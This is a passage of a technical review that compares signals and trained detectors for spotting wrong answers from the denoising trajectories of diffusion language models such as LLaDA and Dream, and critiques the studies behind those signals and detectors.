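Vazhentsev and colleagues tested most of these signals on the same models and datasets as the repeated-run scores. They used a parallel sampler for the three masked models, so the number of steps could vary. The table gives the mean PRR over the eight datasets.

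| Signal | LLaDA-1.5 (masked) | Dream (masked) | ReFusion (masked) | DiffusionGemma (uniform-state) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps used | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Remasking count | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Flips | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Dissimilarity, full trajectory | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Early-weighted dissimilarity | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Entropy along the run | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
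| Commitment probability | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

All the signals carry some information, and those that use probabilities usually carry more. Commitment probability was the best signal on LLaDA-1.5 and Dream, and entropy along the run was the best on ReFusion and DiffusionGemma. Vazhentsev and colleagues also multiplied commitment probability by dissimilarity to get a score they call D-CoCoA.

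Probabilities from the final denoising step do poorly on these models, unlike commitment probabilities. Perplexity, which averages the final-step log probabilities over the answer, had a mean PRR of 0.09 on LLaDA-1.5, 0.19 on Dream and −0.05 on ReFusion. The commitment score averages in the same way and differs only in using the probabilities from the step at which each token is committed. At that step, the network still has to choose a token for a masked position, whereas the final-step probabilities mostly describe text that is already in place.

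Signals based on change are only useful when a run has more than one step. A one-step run has no flips and its draft is identical to the final text, so these scores can't distinguish one question from another. On MMLU, which has one-token answers, the PRR on LLaDA-1.5 was 0.02 for steps, remasking and flips and −0.05 for dissimilarity. Commitment probability can still vary between questions after a single step, and its PRR was 0.47. Dissimilarity did work on Dream, where its PRR on MMLU was 0.71.

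Dissimilarity also failed on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, with a PRR of 0.03 on LLaDA-1.5, 0.09 on Dream, −0.02 on ReFusion and −0.09 on DiffusionGemma. The number of steps did much better, with PRRs between 0.28 and 0.39. Dissimilarity probably failed because an early draft of a long worked solution differs from the finished one whether or not the result is right.

Noise in the prompt can also make confidence less informative. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) added noise to the inputs of two masked models, LLaDA and Dream, and their confidence became almost useless for separating right answers from wrong ones. The models could still reconstruct the corrupted problem when asked, yet their confidence stayed high on the resulting errors. The paper attributes this to confidence reflecting how well the parts of a solution fit together. The confidence of two autoregressive models still separated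 right answers from wrong ones to some extent, scoring about 0.61 and 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but their advantage over LLaDA was not statistically clear.

### A theorem about dissimilarity

Vazhentsev and colleagues give a theoretical reason for expecting dissimilarity to work. They prove that its expected value is at most the training loss of a masked model:

E[average dissimilarity] ≤ L(θ)

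Here L(θ) is the masked cross-entropy loss of a model with weights θ. The proof masks part of a text from the data and has the model guess the whole text. If the model's probabilities are exactly right, a guess with probability p is wrong with probability 1 − p, which is never more than −ln p (for p = 0.6, the values are 0.40 and 0.51). Because the guess is the most likely text, its chance of error is also at most the average of −ln p over all texts the model might produce, which is the entropy of the missing text. This entropy is at most the sum of the entropies at the separate masked positions, and the loss measures that sum. Averaging over all levels of masking gives the result.

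If drafts often differ from the true text, the loss must be high, but a low dissimilarity is compatible with any loss. The bound is also loose for long texts, because the loss adds up over tokens while dissimilarity can't exceed 1. For example, a text of 100 tokens with a loss of 0.5 nats per token has a total loss of 50 nats, so the theorem only guarantees that the dissimilarity is at most 50.

The bound's assumptions are also far from practice. It requires perfect calibration, meaning the model's probabilities match the true ones for every masked text. In *The Confidence Paradox*, Li, Liu and Zhang (2026) measured LLaDA-8B's expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, at 31.2% on mathematical reasoning. Vazhentsev and colleagues extend the bound to miscalibrated models by adding a term ε for the average gap between the model's probability for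 its guess and the true probability. Nobody can calculate ε for a given model, because the true probabilities are unknown.

The more serious gap is that y in the theorem is a true text from the data, whereas the score used in practice compares the drafts with the model's own output. In the example, the five drafts have a dissimilarity of 0.40 when compared with the model's output, but 0.60 when compared with the true answer, Lyon. For a stable error, with Paris at all five steps, the dissimilarity would be 0 against the model's output and 1 against the true answer. The theorem therefore provides no guarantee for a single generated answer, as Vazhentsev and colleagues acknowledge, and the case for using dissimilarity depends on the measured PRR.

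### Right answers that disappear

In the Saint-Exupéry example, the model had the right answer at the second and third steps and then lost it. Wang and colleagues call this temporal oscillation and measured how often it happens in two masked models, LLaDA-8B-Instruct and LLaDA-1.5. They read an answer from the clean prediction at every step and checked it against the reference. On GSM8K, with up to 128 tokens per output and 64 denoising steps, 68.5% of LLaDA-8B-Instruct's final answers were right, but the right answer appeared at some step in 80.5% of runs. In one run, the clean prediction had the correct answer, 25, at step 55, but the final answer at step 64 was 2.

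The difference of 12 percentage points amounts to 38% of the wrong final answers. The other 62% came from runs in which the right answer never appeared. Some of those runs may have moved between wrong answers, which an instability score could detect, while others may have kept the same wrong answer throughout.

For LLaDA-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, the gap was 8.9 points with 256 tokens and 2.1 with 512. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, it stayed between 11 and 13 points at all three lengths. Luck accounts for part of these gaps, because a run that passes through many different answers has more chances to hit the right one.

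Knowing that a correct answer appeared at some point in a run does not help much in picking it out. Wang and colleagues chose each run's final answer by a weighted vote over its drafts. With equal weights, accuracy on GSM8K at 128 tokens fell from 68.5% to 68.0%. With weights that increased exponentially towards the end of the run, it rose to 70.1%, recovering 1.6 of the 12 points.

On all four sets of mathematical problems, temporal semantic entropy was lower on average for questions that the models answered correctly. This fits the idea that unstable drafts accompany errors, but the averages don't show how much the entropy values for correct and incorrect answers overlap, so they can't be used to calculate an AUROC or PRR.

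Wang and colleagues also used the score as a training reward, which tests more directly whether stability and correctness go together. They excluded the first half of the steps, where the drafts were too rough, and any draft without a readable answer. Rewarding LLaDA-8B-Instruct for stability alone, without any correct answers to learn from, raised its accuracy on the number game Countdown by an average of 24.7 points. But on Sudoku at 512 tokens, accuracy fell from 5.5% to 3.3%. On average, fewer than 5% of the intermediate Sudoku answers were right, so greater consistency would mostly have meant repeating wrong ones. Sudoku accuracy rose by about 3 points at the two shorter lengths, so low initial accuracy does not fully explain the drop. Training also shortened the answers, and Wang and colleagues suspect that shorter texts may oscillate less simply because they are shorter.

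### Entropy at the moment of commitment

Weng and colleagues tested TRE on 800 questions each from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CommonsenseQA, with 64 and 128 denoising steps. The mean AUROC was 0.827 for LLaDA-8B-Instruct and 0.811 for Dream-7B-Instruct. Both are masked models and ran at temperature 0. The highest AUROC was 0.881 on HotpotQA and the lowest was 0.750 on CommonsenseQA, both with LLaDA at 64 steps.

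The best untrained alternative, EigenScore, averaged 0.632 on LLaDA and 0.698 on Dream. On Dream, TRE matched TraceDet, a trained detector, at 0.808. TRE's lead over the other untrained methods may be overstated. The LLaDA averages for semantic entropy and lexical similarity, 0.559 and 0.601, are identical to those in the OSCAR study, and so is the TriviaQA score for semantic entropy. Separate experiments are unlikely to produce identical figures, so both groups probably took them from an earlier publication. If so, those figures were measured on different answers from the ones used to test TRE.

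The labeling may also have made the task easier. GPT-4o mini judged each answer against the reference, then rechecked the answers it had marked wrong. Weng and colleagues dropped a question if the two verdicts differed. This makes the labels more reliable but also removes borderline cases, which are probably harder for any detector.

They then replaced parts of TRE to find out what each one contributes. The table shows AUROC in percent for 128 steps.

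| Variant | LLaDA TriviaQA | LLaDA HotpotQA | LLaDA CommonsenseQA | Dream TriviaQA | Dream HotpotQA | Dream CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All positions | 64.0 | 70.9 | 75.7 | 74.6 | 73.8 | 63.9 |
| Positions still masked | 63.9 | 70.8 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 75.7 | 60.2 |
| Tokens committed earlier | 53.9 | 84.0 | 60.2 | 62.1 | 62.9 | 63.4 |
| Newly committed tokens, equal weights | 81.1 | 85.1 | 79.0 | 83.2 | 79.7 | 77.4 |
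| Newly committed tokens, last 30% of steps | 82.4 | 85.4 | 79.0 | 83.5 | 80.2 | 77.7 |
| TRE | 82.2 | 85.6 | 79.0 | 83.9 | 80.6 | 77.7 |

Restricting the score to newly committed tokens coincides with a gain of up to 18 points on TriviaQA with LLaDA. The late weighting that gives TRE its name adds at most 1.1 points over equal weights.

The large gain could come from the choice of tokens or from the method of aggregation, though. Weng and colleagues define the entropies in the first three rows as averages per token, while TRE is a sum. If the variants follow those definitions, the comparison changes both. The table has no row with the average entropy of the newly committed tokens, which would separate the two effects.

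### Uncertainty or length?

TRE is a sum over tokens, so it grows with the length of the answer. If the model had written a ten-token sentence about Saint-Exupéry's birthplace instead of a five-token one, again with the city last and with entropies of 0.69 for the city and 0.2 for each of the other tokens, TRE would rise from 1.09 to 1.59, although the model would be just as unsure about the city. If wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, some of them could have a high TRE just because of their length.

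Weng and colleagues chose the sum because they consider an answer risky if it contains a few very uncertain tokens or many moderately uncertain ones, and an average would miss the second kind of risk. In their appendix, they argue that the count alone does not explain the effect, because the sum also depends on the entropies. This argument is based on the formula, and no experiment there holds answer length constant. They did vary the generation length and found that TRE kept working, but this changes the space available to all answers and does not show whether longer answers within one dataset get higher scores.

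Some of their other results show that length can't be the whole explanation. In the analysis that led to TRE, they used the average entropy of newly committed tokens over the last 30% of steps. On LLaDA with 64 steps, this average separated wrong answers from right ones better than the averages for the other groups of tokens did. With 128 steps, it was best on two of the three datasets and nearly tied for first on TriviaQA.

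Vazhentsev and colleagues ran the closest thing to a control, testing the likelihood estimate from random masking both as a sum and divided by the number of tokens. On TriviaQA, which is also one of TRE's datasets, dividing by length lowered the PRR for all three masked models: from 0.31 to 0.09 on LLaDA-1.5, from 0.48 to 0.37 on Dream and from 0.45 to 0.19 on ReFusion. Length therefore seems to carry information about errors on these questions. In translation, the effect depends on the model. Dividing by length raised the PRR on Dream from 0.00 to 0.45 for French and from 0.06 to 0.46 for German, and on ReFusion it raised both by 0.05. On LLaDA-1.5 it lowered the PRR from 0.29 to 0.19 for French and from 0.32 to 0.24 for German.

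Their commitment score, also a per-token average, reached a PRR of 0.43 on TriviaQA with LLaDA-1.5 and 0.68 with Dream, so uncertainty at commitment can evidently detect errors without relying on length. TRE likely combines this signal with an effect of length, but measuring each part would require comparing TRE's AUROC with those of the per-token average and of length alone. Until that is done, TRE is best used on short answers of similar length, and its scores on long texts should be treated with more caution.

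The number of steps and the remasking count may also reflect the answer's length, because a longer answer usually needs more steps and has more positions that can be remasked.

### Early steps or late ones?

The early-weighted dissimilarity and TRE both use the weight t/T, but the first emphasizes the beginning of the run and the second the end. This is because Vazhentsev and colleagues, who define the dissimilarity score, count t down from T to 1 as the noise disappears, while Weng and colleagues, who define TRE, count it up.

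The two choices are compatible because the scores measure different things. Dissimilarity measures how far a draft is from the final text, so early weighting penalizes runs that take longer to settle. TRE measures the model's uncertainty about tokens as they become final. When a sampler commits the most confident predictions first, names and dates tend to come late. In the Saint-Exupéry run, the words "He was born in" are easy and the city comes last, so late weighting gives more influence to the one token that determines whether the answer is true.

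Late steps can also differ from early ones simply because they fill a different part of the text. Many samplers fill the text in blocks from left to right, and Wang and colleagues found that entropy falls within a block and jumps when the next one begins. The last steps of such a run fill in the end of the text, where a worked solution usually states its result. Giving late steps more weight therefore favors a position in the answer as much as a stage of denoising.

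Evidence on individual tokens does not fully support either weighting. *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) had LLaDA-8B-Base restore masked words in Wikipedia text over 32 steps. Of the tokens committed at the first step, 63.0% were right, compared with 29.8% at steps 5 to 9 and 47.3% from step 10 onwards. These numbers come from one noise seed, and restoring a word is not the same task as answering a question, but they are evidence against any weight that only rises or only falls with time.

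An early decision can also be premature. *Thinking Diffusion* found that masked models that answer questions about images with written reasoning often generate the final answer token at a very early step, before most of the reasoning exists. Dissimilarity would be low for such a run if the answer then stayed the same, and TRE would give the answer token a small weight.

The choice of weights has mattered little. Early weighting changed the mean PRR of full-trajectory dissimilarity by 0.01 or less on the masked models and by 0.07 on DiffusionGemma. It had a larger effect when Vazhentsev and colleagues computed dissimilarity separately for each block, raising the mean PRR on LLaDA-1.5 from 0.14 to 0.23. Most of that increase came from GSM8K, where the PRR rose from −0.15 to 0.22.

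### Fluctuating confidence in image captions

Diffusion models that describe images show a similar pattern, and their errors are often single words for objects that aren't in the picture. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) traced captions by LaViDa, a model with versions built on LLaDA and Dream. For a kitchen scene, the model correctly committed "person" at step 10 and "noodles" at step 31, both with high confidence. At steps 127 and 128, it added a bowl, a cup and a vase that weren't in the image, with almost no confidence. The paper's three examples illustrate this pattern but can't establish how common it is.

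*When Diffusion Language Models Hesitate* (ICML 2026) examines how a token's confidence changes over the run instead of its value at commitment. In image captions, the confidence of tokens that matched the image converged smoothly, while that of hallucinated tokens fluctuated strongly. The paper's method, VGR (Visual-Guided Refinement), uses this fluctuation to find doubtful spans. It then extracts evidence for them from the image, masks the spans again and lets the model refill them.

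VGR reduced hallucinations on captioning and hallucination benchmarks and recovered details that the first caption had missed. This supports the fluctuation signal only indirectly, because the model also receives new visual evidence when it refills a span, which could improve the caption even if the choice of spans were mediocre. A direct test would measure how well fluctuation ranks wrong tokens above right ones. The DynaHall benchmark from *Before the Token Commits* (2026) would suit this test. It contains 8,000 yes-or-no statements about objects, counts, attributes and relations in images, and was made for studying the trajectories of diffusion models.

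## Can a detector be trained on denoising trajectories?

The scores above apply a fixed formula to the record of a run. Weng and colleagues, for example, designed TRE to sum the entropies of newly committed tokens and favor late steps. A trained detector replaces the formula with a small neural network. Its developers run a diffusion model on questions with known answers, label each output right or wrong, and train the network to predict the labels from the record. For a new run, the network outputs the probability that the answer is wrong. The diffusion model doesn't change, and one run per question is enough.

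TraceDet, DynHD, DeMTS and TDGNet are all detectors trained on denoising trajectories, and they differ mainly in what information they take from them. All four use the same two masked models, LLaDA-8B-Instruct and Dream-7B-Instruct.

### Learning from token entropies

*TraceDet* (Chang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a table of entropies with a row for each denoising step and a column for each token position. One network takes the table as input and gives each step a probability of being kept. It then samples a mask from these probabilities and sets the rows of the steps that aren't kept to zero. A second network averages the masked table over the steps to get one number per position, then converts these numbers into the probability of an error.

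Training minimizes the prediction error plus a penalty for each step:

β · [p ln(p/τ) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − τ))]

Here τ is the target share of steps the detector keeps, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With τ = 0.25, the expression in brackets is 0 for p = 0.25 and 0.95 for p = 0.9, so training favors keeping a step that often only if the step helps predict errors. TraceDet worked best with τ between 0.2 and 0.3.

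Selecting steps matters less than training the detector. An untrained average of the entropies had a mean AUROC of 0.63 on LLaDA and 0.65 on Dream. A detector trained on all steps reached 0.69 and 0.78, and the full TraceDet, which also selects steps, reached 0.72 and 0.81. Each dataset had only 200 test questions. If half the answers are wrong, an AUROC of 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.04, so a gain of 0.02 or 0.03 in one setting could be luck. However, selection helped in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and number of steps.

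A masked model fills a fixed number of positions, so when an answer is short, many columns of TraceDet's table can contain only end-of-text padding. *DynHD* (Qian, Tan and colleagues, 2026) drops the padding and reduces each step to the mean entropy of the remaining positions, the highest entropy, and the mean of the k highest. A separate network, trained only on runs with correct answers, predicts these three numbers from the question and the step number. Its predictions across the steps give the expected curve for a correct answer to that question.

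Suppose the highest entropy is expected to fall through 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 over five steps, but the actual values are 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7. With equal weights, the average departure from the expected curve is 0.26. The rise from 0.5 to 0.7 is a rebound, which Qian and colleagues found typical of wrong answers. The detector receives both curves and the change at each step, learns a weight for every step, and outputs a probability of error. Two extra training terms push the weighted departures and rebounds to be small on right answers and large on wrong ones. Because both curves are already fixed, these terms can only shift the weights between steps.

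Removing either term lowered AUROC on LLaDA by about one point, but keeping the padding lowered the mean from 0.85 to 0.75. DynHD therefore depends heavily on ignoring padding. It is unclear how much the expected curve contributes, because no variant in Qian and colleagues' ablation removes it from the detector's input.

DynHD's three numbers don't show which tokens were uncertain together. *DeMTS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps both dimensions of the table by treating it as a multivariate time series, a set of quantities measured at the same moments, like temperature and air pressure at a weather station. Token positions don't work well as these quantities, because the fourth token may be a city in one answer and a verb in another. DeMTS therefore distributes the tokens over 32 or 48 learned variables, using each token's entropy, position and contextual embedding from the diffusion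 model.

Before assigning tokens to variables, the detector subtracts the step's mean entropy from each token's entropy and divides by the step's standard deviation. Entropies of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 become −0.58 three times and 1.73, and entropies ten times smaller give the same values. This removes the general decline of entropy during a run but keeps the contrast between tokens. One attention layer then relates the variables to each other at each step, with more influence late in the run, and another follows each variable over time. Two more training terms preserve the size and direction of local entropy changes, which averaging tokens into variables could blur.

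On LLaDA, replacing the learned variables with raw positions lowered the mean AUROC from 0.87 to 0.80, the largest drop in the ablation. Removing the normalization lowered it to 0.84, and removing the relations between variables lowered it to 0.81. No variant leaves out the contextual embeddings, so the results don't show how much of the performance comes from uncertainty and how much from the content of the answer.

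### Following attention

Hemmat, Torr and colleagues (2026), in *TDGNet*, use no entropies. Their detector reads attention weights, which determine how much each token's representation draws on every other token. TDGNet averages the weights in the model's last layer and links token j to token i wherever i's attention to j exceeds a threshold. It builds such a graph at four points: the start of the run, halfway, three quarters of the way through, and the end. At each point, token i receives an average message from the tokens it attends to:

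mᵢ = (1/|N(i)|) · Σⱼ ψ(hⱼ, hᵢ, eⱼᵢ)

N(i) is the set of these tokens, h is a token's hidden state (the model's internal vector for it), e is the attention weight, and ψ is a learned function. The message updates a memory for each token. At the end, TDGNet weights the memories over time, averages them over tokens, and outputs the probability of an error.

Removing all links lowered the AUROC on LLaDA from 0.72 to 0.43 on TriviaQA and from 0.65 to 0.40 on CommonsenseQA. Hemmat and colleagues conclude that isolated hidden states are not enough. But in their equations a hidden state reaches the memory only through a message, so removing the links also cuts off the hidden states. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the links from that of the hidden states, and scores this far below 0.5 suggest that the reduced network was not working properly.

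The comparison with CHARM, a detector that reads the graph at a single step, is better evidence of how much following a run helps. CHARM averaged 0.66 at its best step, halfway through, and TDGNet averaged 0.68. TDGNet can also mark single tokens as wrong, with an AUROC of 0.85 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.83 for CHARM and 0.71 for token entropy.

### Comparing the results

The table gives the mean AUROC across TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CommonsenseQA, with untrained TRE for comparison. The averages exclude the mathematical problems that TDGNet's study also included.

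| Detector | Source of correctness labels | Test questions per dataset | Denoising steps | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceDet | Qwen3-8B | 200 | 64 and 128 | 0.720 | 0.808 |
| DynHD | GPT-4o mini | 300 | 64 and 128 | 0.842 | 0.843 |
| DeMTS | Qwen3-8B | 200 | 64 and 128 | 0.873 | 0.874 |
| TDGNet | text match | 300 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| TRE (untrained) | GPT-4o mini | 800 | 64 and 128 | 0.827 | 0.811 |

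DynHD trained on 1,400 questions per dataset and validated on 300. TDGNet trained on 1,500 and validated on 300, while DeMTS trained on 1,600 and validated on 200. For CommonsenseQA, TraceDet and DeMTS compared the chosen option with the correct one instead of using a language model as judge.

TDGNet's row is the least comparable because its runs had only 16 steps, its answers had at most 32 tokens, and its labels were based on word overlap. The other rows are also less comparable than they look. TraceDet's scores in the DynHD and DeMTS studies match the originals to the last digit in all 12 settings, so both groups evidently copied them. DynHD's 12-point lead on LLaDA therefore reflects different labels and test questions as well as a different detector.

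The OSCAR and TRE studies share baseline figures that probably come from Chang and colleagues, who report the same numbers. The TRE study's EigenScore figures also match Chang and colleagues' results.

The comparison between TRE and TraceDet has the same weakness. TRE leads by 0.107 on LLaDA but by only 0.003 on Dream, and the TRE study left out borderline answers. I read these numbers as evidence that a good score doesn't require training on labels, not as a measure of how much better TRE is.

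Comparisons within one study are safer. In the TraceDet study, training raised the AUROC above that of a plain average of entropies by 9 points on LLaDA and 16 on Dream. In the DynHD study, a plain average reached an AUROC of only 0.58 on LLaDA. Training has a smaller advantage over a well-chosen untrained score. Vazhentsev and colleagues trained two older detectors on the internal states of LLaDA-1.5 and measured a mean PRR of 0.36 for SAPLMA and 0.37 for TAD. On the same tasks, the commitment score reached 0.33 without labels, and KLE reached 0.36 with repeated runs. SAPLMA's PRR ranged from 0.59 on German translation to 0.04 on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, even though it was trained each time on the same kind of task it was tested on.

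### Testing on an unfamiliar dataset

Vazhentsev and colleagues object that TraceDet and DynHD are strictly supervised and so can't adapt easily to new tasks. Qian and colleagues tested this by training a detector on one dataset and applying it unchanged to another. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with DeMTS. The table gives the AUROC.

| Training data | Test data | TraceDet | DynHD | DeMTS |
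|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 0.731 | 0.854 | 0.822 |
| TriviaQA | CommonsenseQA | 0.615 | 0.686 | 0.702 |
| HotpotQA | TriviaQA | 0.574 | 0.733 | 0.741 |
| HotpotQA | CommonsenseQA | 0.650 | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| CommonsenseQA | TriviaQA | 0.748 | 0.736 | 0.748 |
| CommonsenseQA | HotpotQA | 0.662 | 0.712 | 0.736 |
| Average | | 0.663 | 0.729 | 0.735 |

On datasets they were not trained on, DynHD and DeMTS score an average of 11 and 14 points lower than on those they were trained on, and DeMTS's lead over DynHD nearly disappears. DynHD loses nothing when trained on TriviaQA and tested on HotpotQA, but its score falls to 0.733 when the two are swapped, so a similar answer format alone does not explain why the first transfer succeeds.

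TDGNet has more trouble with unfamiliar datasets. On LLaDA, its AUROC on them ranged from 0.49 to 0.62 and averaged 0.57. The detector trained on mathematics did no better than chance on CommonsenseQA.

TRE averaged above 0.81 on both models without training on any dataset. Its labels were different, but a user with a new kind of question and no labeled examples still has little reason to prefer one of these trained detectors. The four studies also don't show how well a detector works on a model it wasn't trained on, since each study trains and tests separate detectors for LLaDA and Dream. They cover only short questions about facts and common sense, except that TDGNet was also tested on math problems. Qian and colleagues list summaries, dialogue and code among the tasks still to be tested.

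### Falsehood or a shortcut?

Training on labels may give a detector one advantage over a simple measure of instability, because the detector can learn that some unstable runs end in correct answers and some stable ones in wrong answers. Hemmat and colleagues describe an example of each. In an arithmetic problem about blankets, the diffusion model's draft broke down into repeated fragments halfway through, then recovered and reached the right answer, 10. TDGNet correctly didn't flag it. When asked whether the Kanni and the Bloodhound, two dog breeds, came from the same continent, the model wrongly answered "Yes" from the first step to the last, and TDGNet flagged the error.

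Two cases are too few to show how often this works. In the second, the detector may have flagged "Yes" because that answer was often wrong in the training data, without using anything about these dogs. Like the untrained scores, a detector that receives only entropies can't distinguish a true answer from a false one if both have the same entropies.

A detector can get a respectable AUROC from question type alone. Suppose half the questions in a dataset ask for yes or no and the model gets 30% of them wrong, while the other half ask for a name and it gets 70% wrong. A detector that recognizes only the question type, and scores every name above every yes or no, has an AUROC of 0.70, even though it can't tell right answers from wrong ones within either type.

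The inputs leave room for such shortcuts:

- TraceDet keeps a separate entropy for each position, padding included, so it can pick up the length of the answer. DynHD removes the padding, but the highest of twenty entropies still tends to exceed the highest of five.
- DynHD's expected curve depends on the question, and the detector receives this curve as an input. It could learn which questions are hard without using the run.
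- DeMTS receives contextual embeddings, which carry information about the words themselves.

The way researchers collect answers can also give a detector a shortcut. Hemmat and colleagues found that Dream often collapsed into repeated punctuation, so they collected right answers at temperatures of 0 to 0.1 and wrong ones at 0.7 to 1.0. A detector could then do well on Dream by recognizing the temperature. In the DeMTS study, the judge is instructed to mark both garbled text and correct text that doesn't answer the question as hallucinations. A detector therefore gets credit for catching outputs that are not false statements.

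Detectors may do worse on unfamiliar datasets because they learn something about the dataset they were trained on, but the drop in performance doesn't prove this. Qian and colleagues observed that entropy falls at different rates on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, so even a real sign of error might look different or need a different threshold on each. A better test would use questions that a model gets right with some noise seeds and wrong with others, so that the same questions appear in both groups. Answer length could also be matched. None of the four studies reports such a test, or a baseline that uses only the question.

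### Inputs in an embedding-space model

All these results come from masked models. Whether someone could build the same detectors for an embedding-space model depends first on which detector inputs that model provides.

| Input | Detectors that use it | CDCD and LangFlow | ELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropies | TraceDet, DynHD, DeMTS | every step | last step only |
| Hidden states or contextual embeddings | TDGNet, DeMTS | every step | every step |
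| Attention weights | TDGNet | every step, if the network uses attention | every step, if the network uses attention |
| Question | DynHD | yes | yes |

TraceDet and DynHD could run on CDCD or LangFlow with little change. On ELF, they would have only a single row of entropies and no trajectory to learn from. DynHD's padding filter is less of an obstacle, because a program checking a finished answer can take the padding positions from the final text. TDGNet suits ELF best because it needs no token probabilities, but it is also the detector with the weakest results on unfamiliar datasets.

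Any of these detectors would need new training to work on an embedding-space model, because a detector's weights are fitted to the hidden states and entropy curves of one model. In an embedding-space model, the noise also falls at all positions together instead of disappearing token by token. A late rebound in entropy, which DynHD treats as a warning sign on LLaDA, may be rare in such a model or may mean something else.

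## Can one run stand in for many?

Repeated runs with different noise seeds show whether a model settles on one answer, but each run takes more compute. A single run could replace them if its denoising trajectory could be used to predict what the other seeds would produce. Amador Díaz López (2026) tested this in *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* by measuring trajectories and seed disagreement on the same questions. The study used four masked diffusion models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Dream and LLaDA-8B. The questions came from MMLU, GSM8K, ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) and Boolean Expressions (true-or-false logic formulas). Each model answered 100 questions from each benchmark 20 times, for a total of 32,000 runs on 1,600 combinations of model and question.

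### Convergence within a run

The convergence curve S(t) is the share of the output's tokens that the sampler has committed, or fixed, by time t, where t goes from 0 at the start of the run to 1 at the end. These models never change a committed token, so the area under the curve equals 1 minus the average commitment time and is large if the sampler commits most tokens early. If the answer is the single letter "B", the area is 0.95 when the sampler commits it 5% of the way through the run and 0.30 when it does so 70% of the way through.

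Amador Díaz López averaged the area over the 20 runs of each question and compared it with the endpoint entropy, the entropy of the 20 final answers. This entropy is 0.20 nats if one run disagrees and 0.69 if the runs split evenly between two answers. The comparison used a regression with a separate baseline for each model and each benchmark:

endpoint entropy = model baseline + benchmark baseline + β · area + error

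The estimate of β was −0.222 (standard error 0.021), so faster convergence goes with more agreement between seeds. The effect is small in absolute terms. Raising the area from 0.5 to 0.9 goes with a 0.09-nat drop in entropy, which is less than half the entropy when one run in 20 differs from the rest.

For outputs of more than one token, β was only −0.089 (p = 0.036). On GSM8K it was −0.026, indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.77). One likely reason is that the area can't vary much for long outputs. If a sampler commits one token per step until a five-token space is full, the commitment times are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and the area is 0.40 in whatever order the tokens appear. For longer texts, the same steady pace gives an area close to 0.5, regardless of the model's uncertainty. A quarter of the 1,600 areas lay between 0.497 and 0.531. In a worked solution, the final number also counts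 no more toward the area than any other token, although the endpoint entropy depends only on that number.

The association appears before the run ends. When Amador Díaz López replaced the area with the share of tokens fixed at a single moment, β was −0.145 a quarter of the way through the run and −0.275 at 90%. These coefficients don't show exactly how much the signal improves, because the spread of S(t) across questions may also change during the run.

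### Fast runs agree, and so do most slow ones

The table divides the 1,600 cases by the area and by how many of the 20 runs gave the most common answer.

| Average area | Most common answer in at least 90% of runs | Most common answer in fewer runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 418 | 1 |
| Below 0.9 | 1,013 | 168 |

The seeds agreed in 99.8% of cases when the area was at least 0.9, and in 86% when it was lower. Seeds therefore almost always agree when convergence is early, and usually agree even when it is slow.

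The way the area is calculated probably explains part of this asymmetry. To reach 0.9, the average token has to become final in the first tenth of the run, which can't happen in a long text that fills its space at a steady pace. Some of the 1,013 slow cases with agreement may therefore be outputs that could not have reached 0.9. Amador Díaz López also tried a cutoff at the top quarter of all areas, but this was 0.919 and has the same problem. A separate cutoff for each model and benchmark would be a better check.

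In 84% of cases, all 20 runs gave the same answer, and only 56 of the 1,600 cases produced three or more different answers. The share of unanimous cases depends on the sampling temperature, which the study does not report. To check whether the many unanimous cases had created the association, Amador Díaz López resampled the data to include more cases with disagreement. The coefficient became stronger, between −0.41 and −0.48. Among the 256 cases with at least two answers, however, the regression showed no clear relation between the area and the entropy (p = 0.22). The area helps predict whether seeds will disagree, but there is little evidence that it predicts how much they will disagree.

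### Predicting the other seeds

The regressions average over 20 runs, so they don't show what one run can predict. To test this, Amador Díaz López picked one run per question at random and trained a logistic classifier on that run's values of S(t) at t = 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90. The classifier predicted whether the other 19 runs would contain more than one answer. All runs on the same benchmark question, from all four models, went into either the training or the test data, so the classifier couldn't memorize which questions cause disagreement. Amador Díaz López repeated the procedure with 500 random choices of runs.

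The classifier detected disagreement with an AUROC of 0.854. A classifier given only the model and the benchmark reached 0.753. This baseline is high because some combinations of model and benchmark hardly ever produce disagreement. Dream Base on the logic formulas and Dream Instruct on ARC-Challenge gave unanimous answers to all 100 questions.

The values of S(t) may also indicate whether an answer is one token or many, which could account for part of the gain. The study reports only a pooled AUROC. A separate AUROC for each benchmark would help settle this and would show whether the prediction works at all on GSM8K.

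Extra runs improve the prediction mainly by supplying more answers. The AUROC from convergence alone stayed between 0.851 and 0.854 with up to five runs, while that from the observed answers reached 0.891 with five. Adding convergence to the answers raised the AUROC by 0.070 with two runs, 0.057 with three and 0.040 with five. One run therefore can't fully replace several, but its trajectory still adds information when a few other runs are available. A system could save computation by repeating a question only when the first run converges slowly.

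These results apply to models that never revise a committed token. Amador Díaz López excluded LLaDA2.1-mini, which can edit tokens after committing them, and did not test continuous models. The classifier predicts whether seeds will disagree rather than whether an answer is wrong, and seeds can agree on a wrong answer.

### Multiplying two kinds of doubt

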